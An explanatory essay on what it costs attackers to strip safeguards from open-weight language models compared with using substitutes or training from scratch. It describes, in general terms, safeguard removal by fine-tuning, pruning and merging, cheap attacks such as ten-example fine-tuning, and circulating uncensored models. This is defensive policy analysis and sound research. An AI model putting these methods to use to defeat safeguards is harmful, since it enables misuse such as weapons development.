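# The cost of tampering with a safeguarded open-weight AI model compared with getting a model that has no safeguards

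## Open weights, safeguards and the routes around them

An open-weight AI model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT-5, keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model only through a service. Developers of both kinds add safeguards, which here means anything done to a model to keep it from helping people cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon.

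Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. Tampering is changing the weights, or the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer), to defeat its safeguards. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to restore the blocked behavior or capability this way. Many researchers are trying to increase that effort. Whether this stops an attacker depends on the attacker's other options, because tampering is only one of several ways to get a model without safeguards.

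### Weights, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Large models have billions of weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, short chunks of characters that are often a word or part of a word. During training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make that error less likely.

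Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The model starts from random weights and is trained on up to trillions of tokens of text. For the biggest models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has not been trained to follow or decline instructions.

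Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant. Part of this is refusal training, in which they train the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind the raters prefer.

Fine-tuning costs less than pretraining mostly because it uses far less text. The computing that a training run needs grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, and both stages adjust the same weights.

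*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of what it took to train a mid-sized model. Training the Allen Institute for AI's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end graphics chips. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, and its main pass covered 5.5 trillion tokens. The other nine or so went to all the fine-tuning stages, including repeat runs to find good settings. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $2.75 million. The main pretraining pass works out at about 36 cents per million tokens, so fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would cost about $36 at that rate. A small run on rented machines would be less efficient, but even if it cost ten times as much, the main pretraining pass would still be more than 5,000 times as expensive.

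Pretraining costs vary widely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data shapes a model's behavior, puts the cost of a 6.9-billion-parameter model at about $35,000 from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anyone who downloads open weights gets the pretraining for free and pays only for the fine-tuning. This low cost is the main attraction of open release for a hospital adapting a model to its medical notes, or for a small language community that no company serves, but it also makes tampering cheap.

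### What each kind of safeguard leaves in the weights

The three main kinds of safeguard that developers can build into a model's weights are refusal training, unlearning and data filtering. They differ in how much hazardous knowledge remains in the released model.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves nearly all of its pretrained knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo a pattern of response. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes techniques of this sort as "often easily reversible with access to the weights". In the institute's own tests of recent open-weight models, safeguards caused little obstruction. Researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of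 all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Removing refusals has become a popular and fairly accessible pastime, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose a capability it already has, but much of that capability seems to remain in the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. That few examples could hardly teach a technical field from nothing, so most of the recovered capability must have been in the weights already.

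Data filtering happens before pretraining. The developer removes text on a hazardous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge as well as the training, which in principle makes the recovery cost higher than for the other two. Recovery cost is the tokens, computing or money an attacker needs to bring a blocked capability back to a stated level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats training-data curation as the state of the art for models that must withstand modification. It cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering out biohazard-related text made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after pretraining did.

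Filtering appears to work when developers remove whole areas of science or engineering, but to do little against simpler tendencies such as toxic language, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a team that tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective, and it leaves open whether filtering can help where harmful and useful skills overlap, as in computer security.

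Two papers from late 2026 give conflicting evidence. In one of them, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on filtered text and interleaved steps of gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model's predictions on an unwanted subject get worse. They chose medical knowledge as the subject to suppress. Bringing the model's predictions on medical papers up to the level of an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as it did after filtering alone. This is a large effect, but the model is far smaller than today's leading models.

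*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on the tenfold figure by re-examining the experiments behind it. Many different sets of weights, or parameterizations, can produce the same behavior, and some are much harder to fine-tune than others. By changing the parameterization of an unfiltered model, the researchers cheaply made it appear as resistant as the filtered one. Slow relearning is therefore poor proof that a model lacks the knowledge. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once parameterization is taken into account. The tenfold figure remains the best-known number in favor of filtering, but it is in dispute.

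### What a developer gives up on release day

Hosted models have a further layer of protection outside the weights. The developer runs programs that screen requests and answers, watches for patterns of misuse, and closes the accounts of people who break the rules. These measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on, and Casper and colleagues describe such tools as trivial to disable. For an open-weight model, only the safeguards inside the weights can hinder a determined attacker.

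A developer also cannot recall open weights once it has released them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. The company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues (2026) consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. A developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

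Because released weights stay available, a model's safeguards have to hold against every method of tampering that anyone devises later. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make tampering onerous. Models already released with weak safeguards also stay available, so the supply of alternatives to tampering does not shrink when newer models become more resistant.

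### Seven routes to an unsafeguarded capability

If a well-safeguarded open-weight model refuses to help someone, they can tamper with the model or find a substitute, meaning another route to a comparable capability.

- Tampering: the attacker downloads the safeguarded model and modifies it until the blocked behavior or capability returns.
- Another open model: some developers release models of similar ability with weaker safeguards, or with none.
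- An older or smaller open model: it does less, but it may already do enough for the purpose.
- A specialized scientific model: systems such as Evo 2, which works on DNA sequences, learn from biological data and offer skills that a chatbot may lack.
- A hosted closed model: the attacker leaves the weights alone and tries to get past the safeguards through the service, with the developer's filters and monitoring still running.
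- Stolen weights: theft or a leak would put a closed model in the attacker's hands without its outer protections, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.
- Training from scratch: the attacker pretrains a new model from random weights, using no existing model, and simply adds no safeguards.

Better tamper resistance raises the cost of tampering but doesn't change the cost of the other six routes around safeguards. The routes also differ in what the attacker gets. An attacker who switches from a strong model to a weaker one loses capability, even if the weaker model is free.

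### Open-weight models in late 2026

The capability an attacker gives up by using open weights depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, relying on sources from 2024 and 2025. The lag is shorter in most of the more recent measurements of general ability.

The newest estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models comes from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached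 Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The lag grows each day until a better open model comes out, so it depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on November 4. Several flagship releases since 2024 were between two and six months behind at launch, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

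Other general measures give similar estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by fitting data on how long a task a model can complete.

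General scores are a poor guide to any particular hazard, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in computer security. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models it tested matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) placed the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. The two groups used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

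Open-weight models six months behind the frontier are still very capable. According to an October 29 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Such models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and roughly $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far.

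## When tamper resistance raises an attacker's cost

Making one route more expensive raises an attacker's cost only until another route becomes cheaper. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) illustrates this with a safe, which an attacker could open by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open, or installing it badly in the first place. The attacker needs only one of these methods, so the cost of opening the safe is the cost of the cheapest one. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment was to bribe someone who knew the combination, for $20,000. If paying that person better raised the bribe to $80,000, the attacker's cost would rise by only $40,000, to $60,000, presumably because the attacker could hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

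Tamper resistance works the same way, and a small model of the attacker's choice shows how much it can achieve.

### How an attacker chooses a route

Suppose an attacker can put a money value on what each route is worth to them and what it costs. They take the route with the greatest value minus cost, or give up if every route costs more than it is worth.

Cost here covers computing, skill, training data, time and the risk of being caught, as well as money. An attacker has to weigh these together, though they are hard to add up. Someone without the skill to tamper can learn it or pay someone else to do it. Avoiding a 1% chance of losing $100,000 is worth about $1,000, or more to a cautious person. The totals differ between attackers, so the cheapest route does too. Schneier points out that organized criminals may be willing to go to jail, while bored graduate students rarely resort to bribery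 or blackmail.

Tamper resistance can raise several of these costs. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for this kind of safeguard, distinguished data costs from computing costs. If an attacker has only a few examples of the harmful task, the defender wants a model that learns no more from them than a model with random weights would. If examples are plentiful, even a model with random weights can learn the task, so the defender has to make the attacker's training take more computing. Henderson and colleagues tested the first approach on a very small language model, training it to recognize people's professions from short biographies while blocking it from learning to identify gender. After fine-tuning on the blocked task, the model did about as well as one with random weights.

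### The cost gap

In the simplest case, every route gives the attacker an equally good model, so only cost matters. Let T be the cost of tampering with a model that has no tamper resistance, S the cost of the cheapest substitute, and r the cost that resistance adds to tampering. The attacker's cost is the smaller of T and S without resistance, and the smaller of T + r and S with it.

T is the cost of tampering with the model when it has no resistance, r is the cost that resistance adds, and S is the cost of the cheapest substitute. If T is less than S, the attacker would tamper with a model that has no resistance. Once the model is resistant, they still tamper if T + r is less than S, which costs them r more. Otherwise they switch to the substitute, which costs them S − T more. Resistance therefore raises their cost by the smaller of r and the cost gap, S − T.

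If T is at least S, the attacker already has no reason to tamper, so tamper resistance doesn't raise their cost.

In a hypothetical example, tampering costs $200 and an equally good substitute costs $500. If the developer makes the model so resistant that tampering costs $50,000, the attacker uses the substitute and pays $300 more than before. The other $49,500 of added tampering cost doesn't affect the attacker.

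| Effect of resistance | Tampering before | Tampering after | Cheapest equal substitute | Attacker pays extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $50,000 | $150 | $0 |
| Some | $200 | $300 | $500 | $100 |
| At its limit | $200 | $50,000 | $500 | $300 |

Once resistance has reached its limit, raising the cost of tampering to $5 million would make no difference to this attacker. The attacker's cost would rise only if the substitute became more expensive, and that usually depends on other developers. Even if every other substitute disappeared, an attacker could still train a model from scratch, so tamper resistance is useful only up to the cost of that training.

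Even a $300 increase in the cost of tampering, from $200 to $500, can put some people off entirely. People who value the capability at between $200 and $500 would have tampered with the unprotected model but now give up. Those who value it at more than $500 pay the extra $300, and those who value it at less than $200 would never have tried. The benefit depends on how many would-be attackers are in the $200 to $500 group and how much harm they would do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of decisions about releasing weights, lists a closely related quantity as unmeasured, namely the number of attackers who depend on easy public access and the harm to expect from them.

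The value of r, the rise in the cost of the cheapest tampering method that works, is also easy to overestimate. Tampering methods include fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging one model with another, and a defense that makes one harder may have no effect on the others. Developers of defenses often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, the most any defense withstood in outside tests was several hundred training steps. They add that it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would delay an attacker for long, and that even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The $50,000 in the example is far more than that.

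### When the substitute is weaker

If the substitute is weaker than the tampered model, an attacker who switches to it loses capability as well as money. Suppose the strong model without its safeguards is worth $10,000 to an attacker, and the $500 substitute is worth $6,000. Before the developer adds tamper resistance, the attacker tampers for $200 and comes out $9,800 ahead. If resistance raises the cost of tampering to $50,000, it is no longer worthwhile, so the attacker takes the substitute and comes out $5,500 ahead. The attacker is $4,300 worse off, with $300 of that in extra spending and $4,000 in lost capability.

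Tamper resistance can therefore make an attacker worse off by at most the extra cost of using a model without safeguards instead, plus the value of the capability they give up by switching. If that model isn't worth using, they can lose at most everything they stood to gain from tampering.

An attacker with more at stake may choose differently. Suppose the strong model is worth $100,000 to them and the weak one $40,000. Paying $50,000 to tamper leaves them $50,000 ahead, while the substitute would leave them only $39,500 ahead, so they tamper. Resistance has cost this attacker $49,800, over ten times what it cost the attacker who switched, but they have the full capability. For a defender worried about a biological weapon, this is the worse outcome, because what the attacker can do matters more than what they spend.

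Putting a dollar value on capability involves guesswork. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, suggests comparing the total cost of reaching a fixed standard of quality. Open weights can save an attacker the fees of a hosted service, but the attacker must then pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. A cheap model that proposes more flaws, including more false alarms, may cost more overall. By this measure, a weaker model that can reach the standard with extra work is an equal substitute at a higher price, while one that can't reach it with any amount of work is no substitute for that purpose.

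An attacker can also wait for a better substitute. Commey treats the arrival of an adequate substitute as a random event with a constant yearly rate. If there are several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft or a foreign release, their rates add up. Two routes that would each take two years on average would together produce a substitute in one year on average. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers wait about 1.05 years on average, and at that rate about 39% would still have no substitute after a year. These rates are illustrative assumptions, but at any constant rate, the longer a resistant model has been out, the less likely its resistance still matters.

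### One-off costs and costs at each use

Altering a model is mostly a one-off cost, because the changes last. Other costs recur with use, such as the computing needed to run the model or the new accounts an attacker needs when a hosted service keeps closing the old ones.

The effect of tamper resistance depends on how much the attacker uses the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tampered model costs $1 per use to run, and that the substitute is a hosted service with $500 of setup and $3 per use. Without resistance, tampering costs $200 plus $1 per use, so it is cheaper at any number of uses. With resistance, it costs $50,000 plus $1 per use, and the two routes cost the same at 24,750 uses. An attacker who needs 1,000 uses will switch to the hosted service and pay $3,500 instead of $1,200. An attacker who needs 100,000 uses will keep tampering, because $150,000 is still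 much less than the $300,500 the service would cost. Resistance adds $49,800 to that attacker's costs, or about 50 cents per use.

Real costs per use vary widely. Commey cites estimates that the simulated network attack AISI priced at about $46 with GLM-5.2 would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. These figures exclude staff time and the cost of obtaining hardware.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) calculates the value of a software attack as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals rarely bother with programs that few people use. Tamper resistance also adds a large one-off cost, so it should deter someone targeting a single victim more than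 someone targeting thousands.

### The argument that resistance is pointless

A common objection to efforts of this kind is that attackers will use something else. Henderson and colleagues raise it against restrictions on access to models, arguing that if one equally capable model is openly available, malicious actors "can simply turn to this alternative". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a related argument against restricting the release of weights. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards of a hosted closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same attack worked on the open-weight Llama 2, so keeping that model's weights private would still have left attackers able to use the hosted one.

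Both arguments concern access to weights, but the reasoning carries over to tamper resistance. It then rests on four premises:

- The substitute is as capable as the tampered model.
- Attackers know about the substitute.
- They can run it.
- Switching to it costs them little.

If all four premises are true of an attacker, the cheapest substitute costs them little, and tamper resistance can add little or nothing to their cost. If even one is false, resistance may add much more. The premises can be true of one attacker and false of another, so it helps to test them on three very different attackers.

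The premise that attackers know about the substitute is false for a novice who has heard of only one open-weight model, at least until the novice searches for others. Criminals with little skill seem to stick to familiar products. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied how people on underground cybercrime forums use AI, using a collection of more than 100 million posts. Most had adopted mainstream products rather than tools built for crime, and the least skilled found AI coding tools less useful than ready-made scripts. The paper also reports encouraging evidence that safeguards have some effect. It covers online crime forums but not organized crime groups or states.

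Many people lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so an ordinary refusal may be enough to stop a novice, even without tamper resistance. Commey's model assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove a model's safeguards, but the safeguards can still be worth having if they deter enough casual misuse to outweigh the nuisance to legitimate users. Tamper resistance adds something only against people who could manage an easy method of tampering but not a hard one. If these people know how to look for a tampering method, they can also look for a substitute model, and they can probably run one. The smaller version of gpt-oss, for example, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

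A state laboratory, by contrast, knows what is available, has the computers to run it, and can switch without much trouble. But the substitute may not be as capable. If the laboratory already has a model as good as the one being released, the cost gap is zero or negative and tamper resistance has no effect. Commey similarly argues that if a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a model leaves the state's capability unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

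If the new model is better than anything the laboratory has, the gap could be millions of dollars. Resistance would then raise the laboratory's cost by the full $49,800 in the example, which it could easily afford. The laboratory would change its choice only if the resistance cost more than the extra capability is worth to it.

A criminal service with many customers also knows the alternatives and can run them. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what its customers want, and an old model may be adequate for writing scam emails. It is less clear that the service would switch. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) proposed that people who attack computers in bulk avoid the fixed cost of building a new attack for as long as the old one is profitable. They tested their predictions on records of two million attack signatures from the security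 company Symantec. The data supported the predictions that these attackers tend to exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and are slow to add new ones.

This suggests that switching often costs more than the objection assumes, but attackers' reluctance to switch doesn't necessarily favor the defender. In Allodi and colleagues' model, an old attack gradually stops working as victims update their software, which eventually forces criminals to invest in a new one. A tampered open-weight model doesn't lose effectiveness this way, so a service that already runs one can keep using it indefinitely. The tamper resistance of newer models becomes a problem only when the service wants to upgrade.

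By then it may have enough customers to absorb the cost. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, examined web applications built on uncensored language models, which lack effective safeguards. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. With that many users, the $49,800 from the example comes to less than $4 per user.

So the objection holds for a well-informed attacker who has ready access to an equally good model. It is weaker when the substitutes are worse than the new model or hard to use, and in those cases the size of r starts to matter.

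### When one attacker shares the result

The calculations so far assume that each attacker does their own tampering, but an altered model is a file that anyone can copy. Sellers of films and music on disc had this problem long before AI developers did. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees, assumes that some users, possibly experts, will always defeat the copy protection on a widely distributed product. Everyone else can then get the unprotected copy from them. The paper calls a system vulnerable to "break-once, break everywhere" attacks if the method that works on one copy works on all of them. DVD copy protection was a clear example, since the code for defeating it spread across websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts.

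Open-weight models have the same weakness, because everyone downloads the same weights. People can use an altered model without understanding how someone altered it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) sort potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to a model developer's. They warn that a team from one of the stronger groups can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to download and run.

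Suppose one person spends $50,000 tampering with the resistant model and posts the altered version, and 999 other people each spend $5 worth of effort finding and downloading it. The average cost is about $55, well below the $200 each person would have paid to tamper with an unprotected model on their own. If the model had been unprotected and someone had shared the altered version, the average would have been about $5. Resistance therefore adds $49,800 to the total, all of it paid by the person who did the tampering.

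Because a tampered model can be shared, the typical attacker's budget matters less than whether anyone is willing both to pay for the tampering and to give the result away. The attacker for whom the model is worth $100,000 would pay, but a criminal who has spent that much has good reason to sell access or keep the model private. Hobbyists often share for free, but few would spend $50,000 first. If tamper resistance raises the cost beyond what hobbyists will pay, it could considerably delay the first public copy, even though it doesn't stop the most determined attackers.

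Many models without safeguards are already available. Lin and colleagues examined 17,104 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and identified 11,598 as uncensored. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. Twenty-five had over a million downloads each, and a third of the uncensored models had also spread to other hosting platforms. These counts overstate the amount of tampering, though, because they include models released without safeguards. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads, and its developer released it without moderation.

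People who download an altered model don't have to tamper with it themselves, but they still have to run it. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, according to Commey. A novice who downloaded an altered copy of a model that size would need someone else to run it for them.

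## Training from scratch as the upper limit on useful resistance

In *Self-Destructing Models*, first circulated in 2022, Henderson and colleagues aimed to make a released model so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch", while keeping it useful for other tasks.

### Measuring a model against random weights

Henderson and colleagues turned their distinction between data costs and computing costs into two measures of how much the released weights help an attacker.

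For the data measure, fix the number of examples of the harmful task, n. The attacker tries a set of training methods on the released weights and keeps the best result, then does the same with random weights. The difference in performance is the data gain:

data gain = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

θ is the released weights, θʳ is random weights, and Dₙ is the n examples. M is the score on the task, and each maximum is taken over the training methods f in the attacker's set F. The size of F roughly represents the attacker's budget, because a larger budget lets the attacker try more methods and settings. An ordinary pretrained model has a large gain because it learns new tasks from few examples. An ideal blocked model has a gain of zero or less, so random weights are at least as good a starting point.

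For the computing measure, fix a level of performance, p, and compare how much computing the attacker needs to reach it from each starting point:

computing gain = C(F, θʳ, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C is the amount of computing the attacker uses to find a model that performs at level p. Researchers can count it in arithmetic operations, training steps or hours. The ideal blocked model has a gain of zero or less, so the attacker saves nothing by starting from it.

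In their experiment with biographies, Henderson and colleagues tested only the data gain and left the computing gain to future work. They used BERT-tiny, a very small version of the language model BERT, and the blocked task was identifying gender. During defensive training, an algorithm repeatedly fine-tuned a copy of the model on the blocked task, then adjusted the original weights to make the same fine-tuning less effective. Training on the permitted task, recognizing professions, preserved the model's ability to do it.

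The defensive training ran for 50,000 steps. A simulated attacker then had 50 trials to find the best fine-tuning settings and could choose them using the test data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Across six random seeds, the blocked model still matched one that started from random weights, however many examples the attacker had. A simpler defense, meant to remove gender information from the model's internal representations without simulating an attack, made no apparent difference after fine-tuning.

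A defense that simulated 16 steps of fine-tuning withstood attackers who ran up to 1,000, but that result may not carry over to other models. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) trained an image generator to resist removal of a feature that protects artists' pictures from editing. A defense that simulated three to five steps failed within one pass through the attacker's 73 paintings. A version that also allowed for a longer attack lasted all 20 passes, with some loss of ordinary image quality. Kang and colleagues still call this a delay, "not security", because the attack ran on a single consumer graphics card.

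### When the protected model is worse than random weights

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) also use training from scratch as their main comparison in *SOPHON*, which adapts simulated attacks to image models. They pretrained an image classifier on ten easily recognized kinds of object and tried to prevent fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The results below are for the best of three fine-tuning methods after 20 passes through the attacker's data.

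| Starting point | Accuracy on the blocked task |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7% |
| Original model | 85.1% |
| Model with an earlier defense that ignores fine-tuning | 86.7% |
| Model protected by SOPHON | 15.2% |

Guessing would score 10%, so the protected model had learned almost nothing. Its accuracy on its original task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. The result was similar when Deng and colleagues tried to block an image generator from learning to make faces. After 20 passes, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator that started from random weights.

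The protected classifier ended up 47.5 points below a model trained from random weights, but a sensible attacker would discard the protected weights and train from scratch to get 62.7%. The attacker's loss is therefore the 22.4 points between 85.1% and 62.7%. Deng and colleagues accordingly describe training from scratch as the attacker's worst case. Their attacks varied but were all forms of ordinary fine-tuning, so an attack designed against this particular defense might do better.

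### Why resistance beyond this point is worth nothing

The same reasoning applies to money, so the cost gap can't be larger than the cost of training a comparable model from scratch minus the cost of tampering with an unprotected one.

Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million to train. If a developer made a similar model so resistant that tampering cost $10 million, an attacker with no cheaper substitute would pretrain a replacement, and the last $7.25 million of resistance would be wasted. The limit is much lower for a small model, so the $50,000 of resistance in the earlier example would be excessive for one that costs $5,000 to pretrain.

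The limit may be even lower, because an attacker doesn't have to discard all of the model's weights. Henderson and colleagues point out that the attacker could reset part of the network and retrain it, though this would lose some of the benefit of pretraining. If a defense is concentrated in a few layers, replacing those layers could cost much less than replacing the whole model. Kang and colleagues had to assume that the attacker couldn't get unprotected copies of the parts they had modified, since swapping those in would undo the defense without any training.

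Training a chatbot from scratch also takes a step that these experiments didn't need. BERT-tiny and the image models could learn the blocked task directly from examples, even from random weights. A few thousand examples of harmful advice aren't enough to train a capable chatbot, so the attacker has to pretrain it on ordinary text first. That text is easy to find; Olmo 3's developers, for instance, published their training data and code along with the weights.

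An attacker who can afford pretraining could therefore build an equivalent model and fine-tune it on the same few harmful examples. By this comparison, the released weights save the attacker computing but no data. For a language model, then, the most important measure is the computing saved, which Henderson and colleagues didn't test. For an unprotected model, that saving is roughly the price of pretraining.

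### What pretraining costs

Training a model from scratch costs from less than $100 to hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on how capable the model has to be. The low figure is for a model about as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight chips.

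*Puro-2B* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model that a small laboratory trained on consumer graphics cards with a budget of $5,090. Training it on one card would have taken about two and a half years. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives the cost of a larger open model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the amount of computing used to train the company's two open-weight models, but not the price. At the top end, Epoch AI has estimated the cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

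| Model | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 equivalent, January 2026 | 24 | $73 |
| Puro-2B | 22,500 | Up to $5,090 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Just over 210,000 | About $0.4 million |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 | €0.5 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | About $4.2 million |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million |

The chips differ, so the hours are only roughly comparable. The gpt-oss prices assume $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3, at which gpt-oss-120b would cost between $3.2 million and $6.3 million to train.

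Most of these figures cover only the training of the finished model, but developers spend far more on experiments, data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating artificial training data for Olmo 3 took another 4.9 million hours on an older type of chip. In an earlier study of leading models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs.

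An attacker could avoid much of this cost. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor could learn what works from the leading companies and reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. If that were common, companies behind the frontier would devote a larger share of their computing to final runs. MiniMax does but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. An attacker copying a published recipe might pay little more than the price of the final run, while one without a recipe could pay several times as much.

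### How the limit changes over time

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and seven years later Karpathy matched it for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or 2.5 a year. Chip rental prices fell only from $8 an hour to about $3, so most of the reduction came from faster chips and better training methods, which cut the chip-hours from about 5,400 to 24.

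The most capable models, by contrast, have become more expensive to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, reports that the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times as much as in 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The upper limit on useful resistance is therefore higher for a new leading model than it was for earlier ones at release, but it starts to fall as soon as others learn to train an equally capable model for less.

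If the GPT-2 rate applied to gpt-oss-120b, its $4.2 million training cost would fall to about $1.7 million after one year and $270,000 after three. This is a guess at best, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and hobbyists have put years of work into reproducing it cheaply. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports a much faster fall of 13-fold a year, but that is for the cost of using models to reach a given test score, which excludes pretraining.

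### Harmful tasks that don't need a general model

These prices matter only if the attacker needs a model with broad abilities. Some harmful tasks are narrow enough that a model can learn them from very little data with no pretraining. In an experiment by Henderson and colleagues, a model with random weights identified gender from biographies with over 90% accuracy after seeing ten examples, when the text still contained words like "he" and "she". A pretrained model could hardly do better, so the researchers replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their" to make pretraining useful.

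In the original version of the task, then, the data gain was close to zero even without a defense, so no amount of tamper resistance could have hindered the attacker much. The same is probably often true of classifying text or images. For example, Henderson and colleagues worry about governments adapting language models to identify dissidents, but a government with many labeled messages might do well enough by training its own small classifier.

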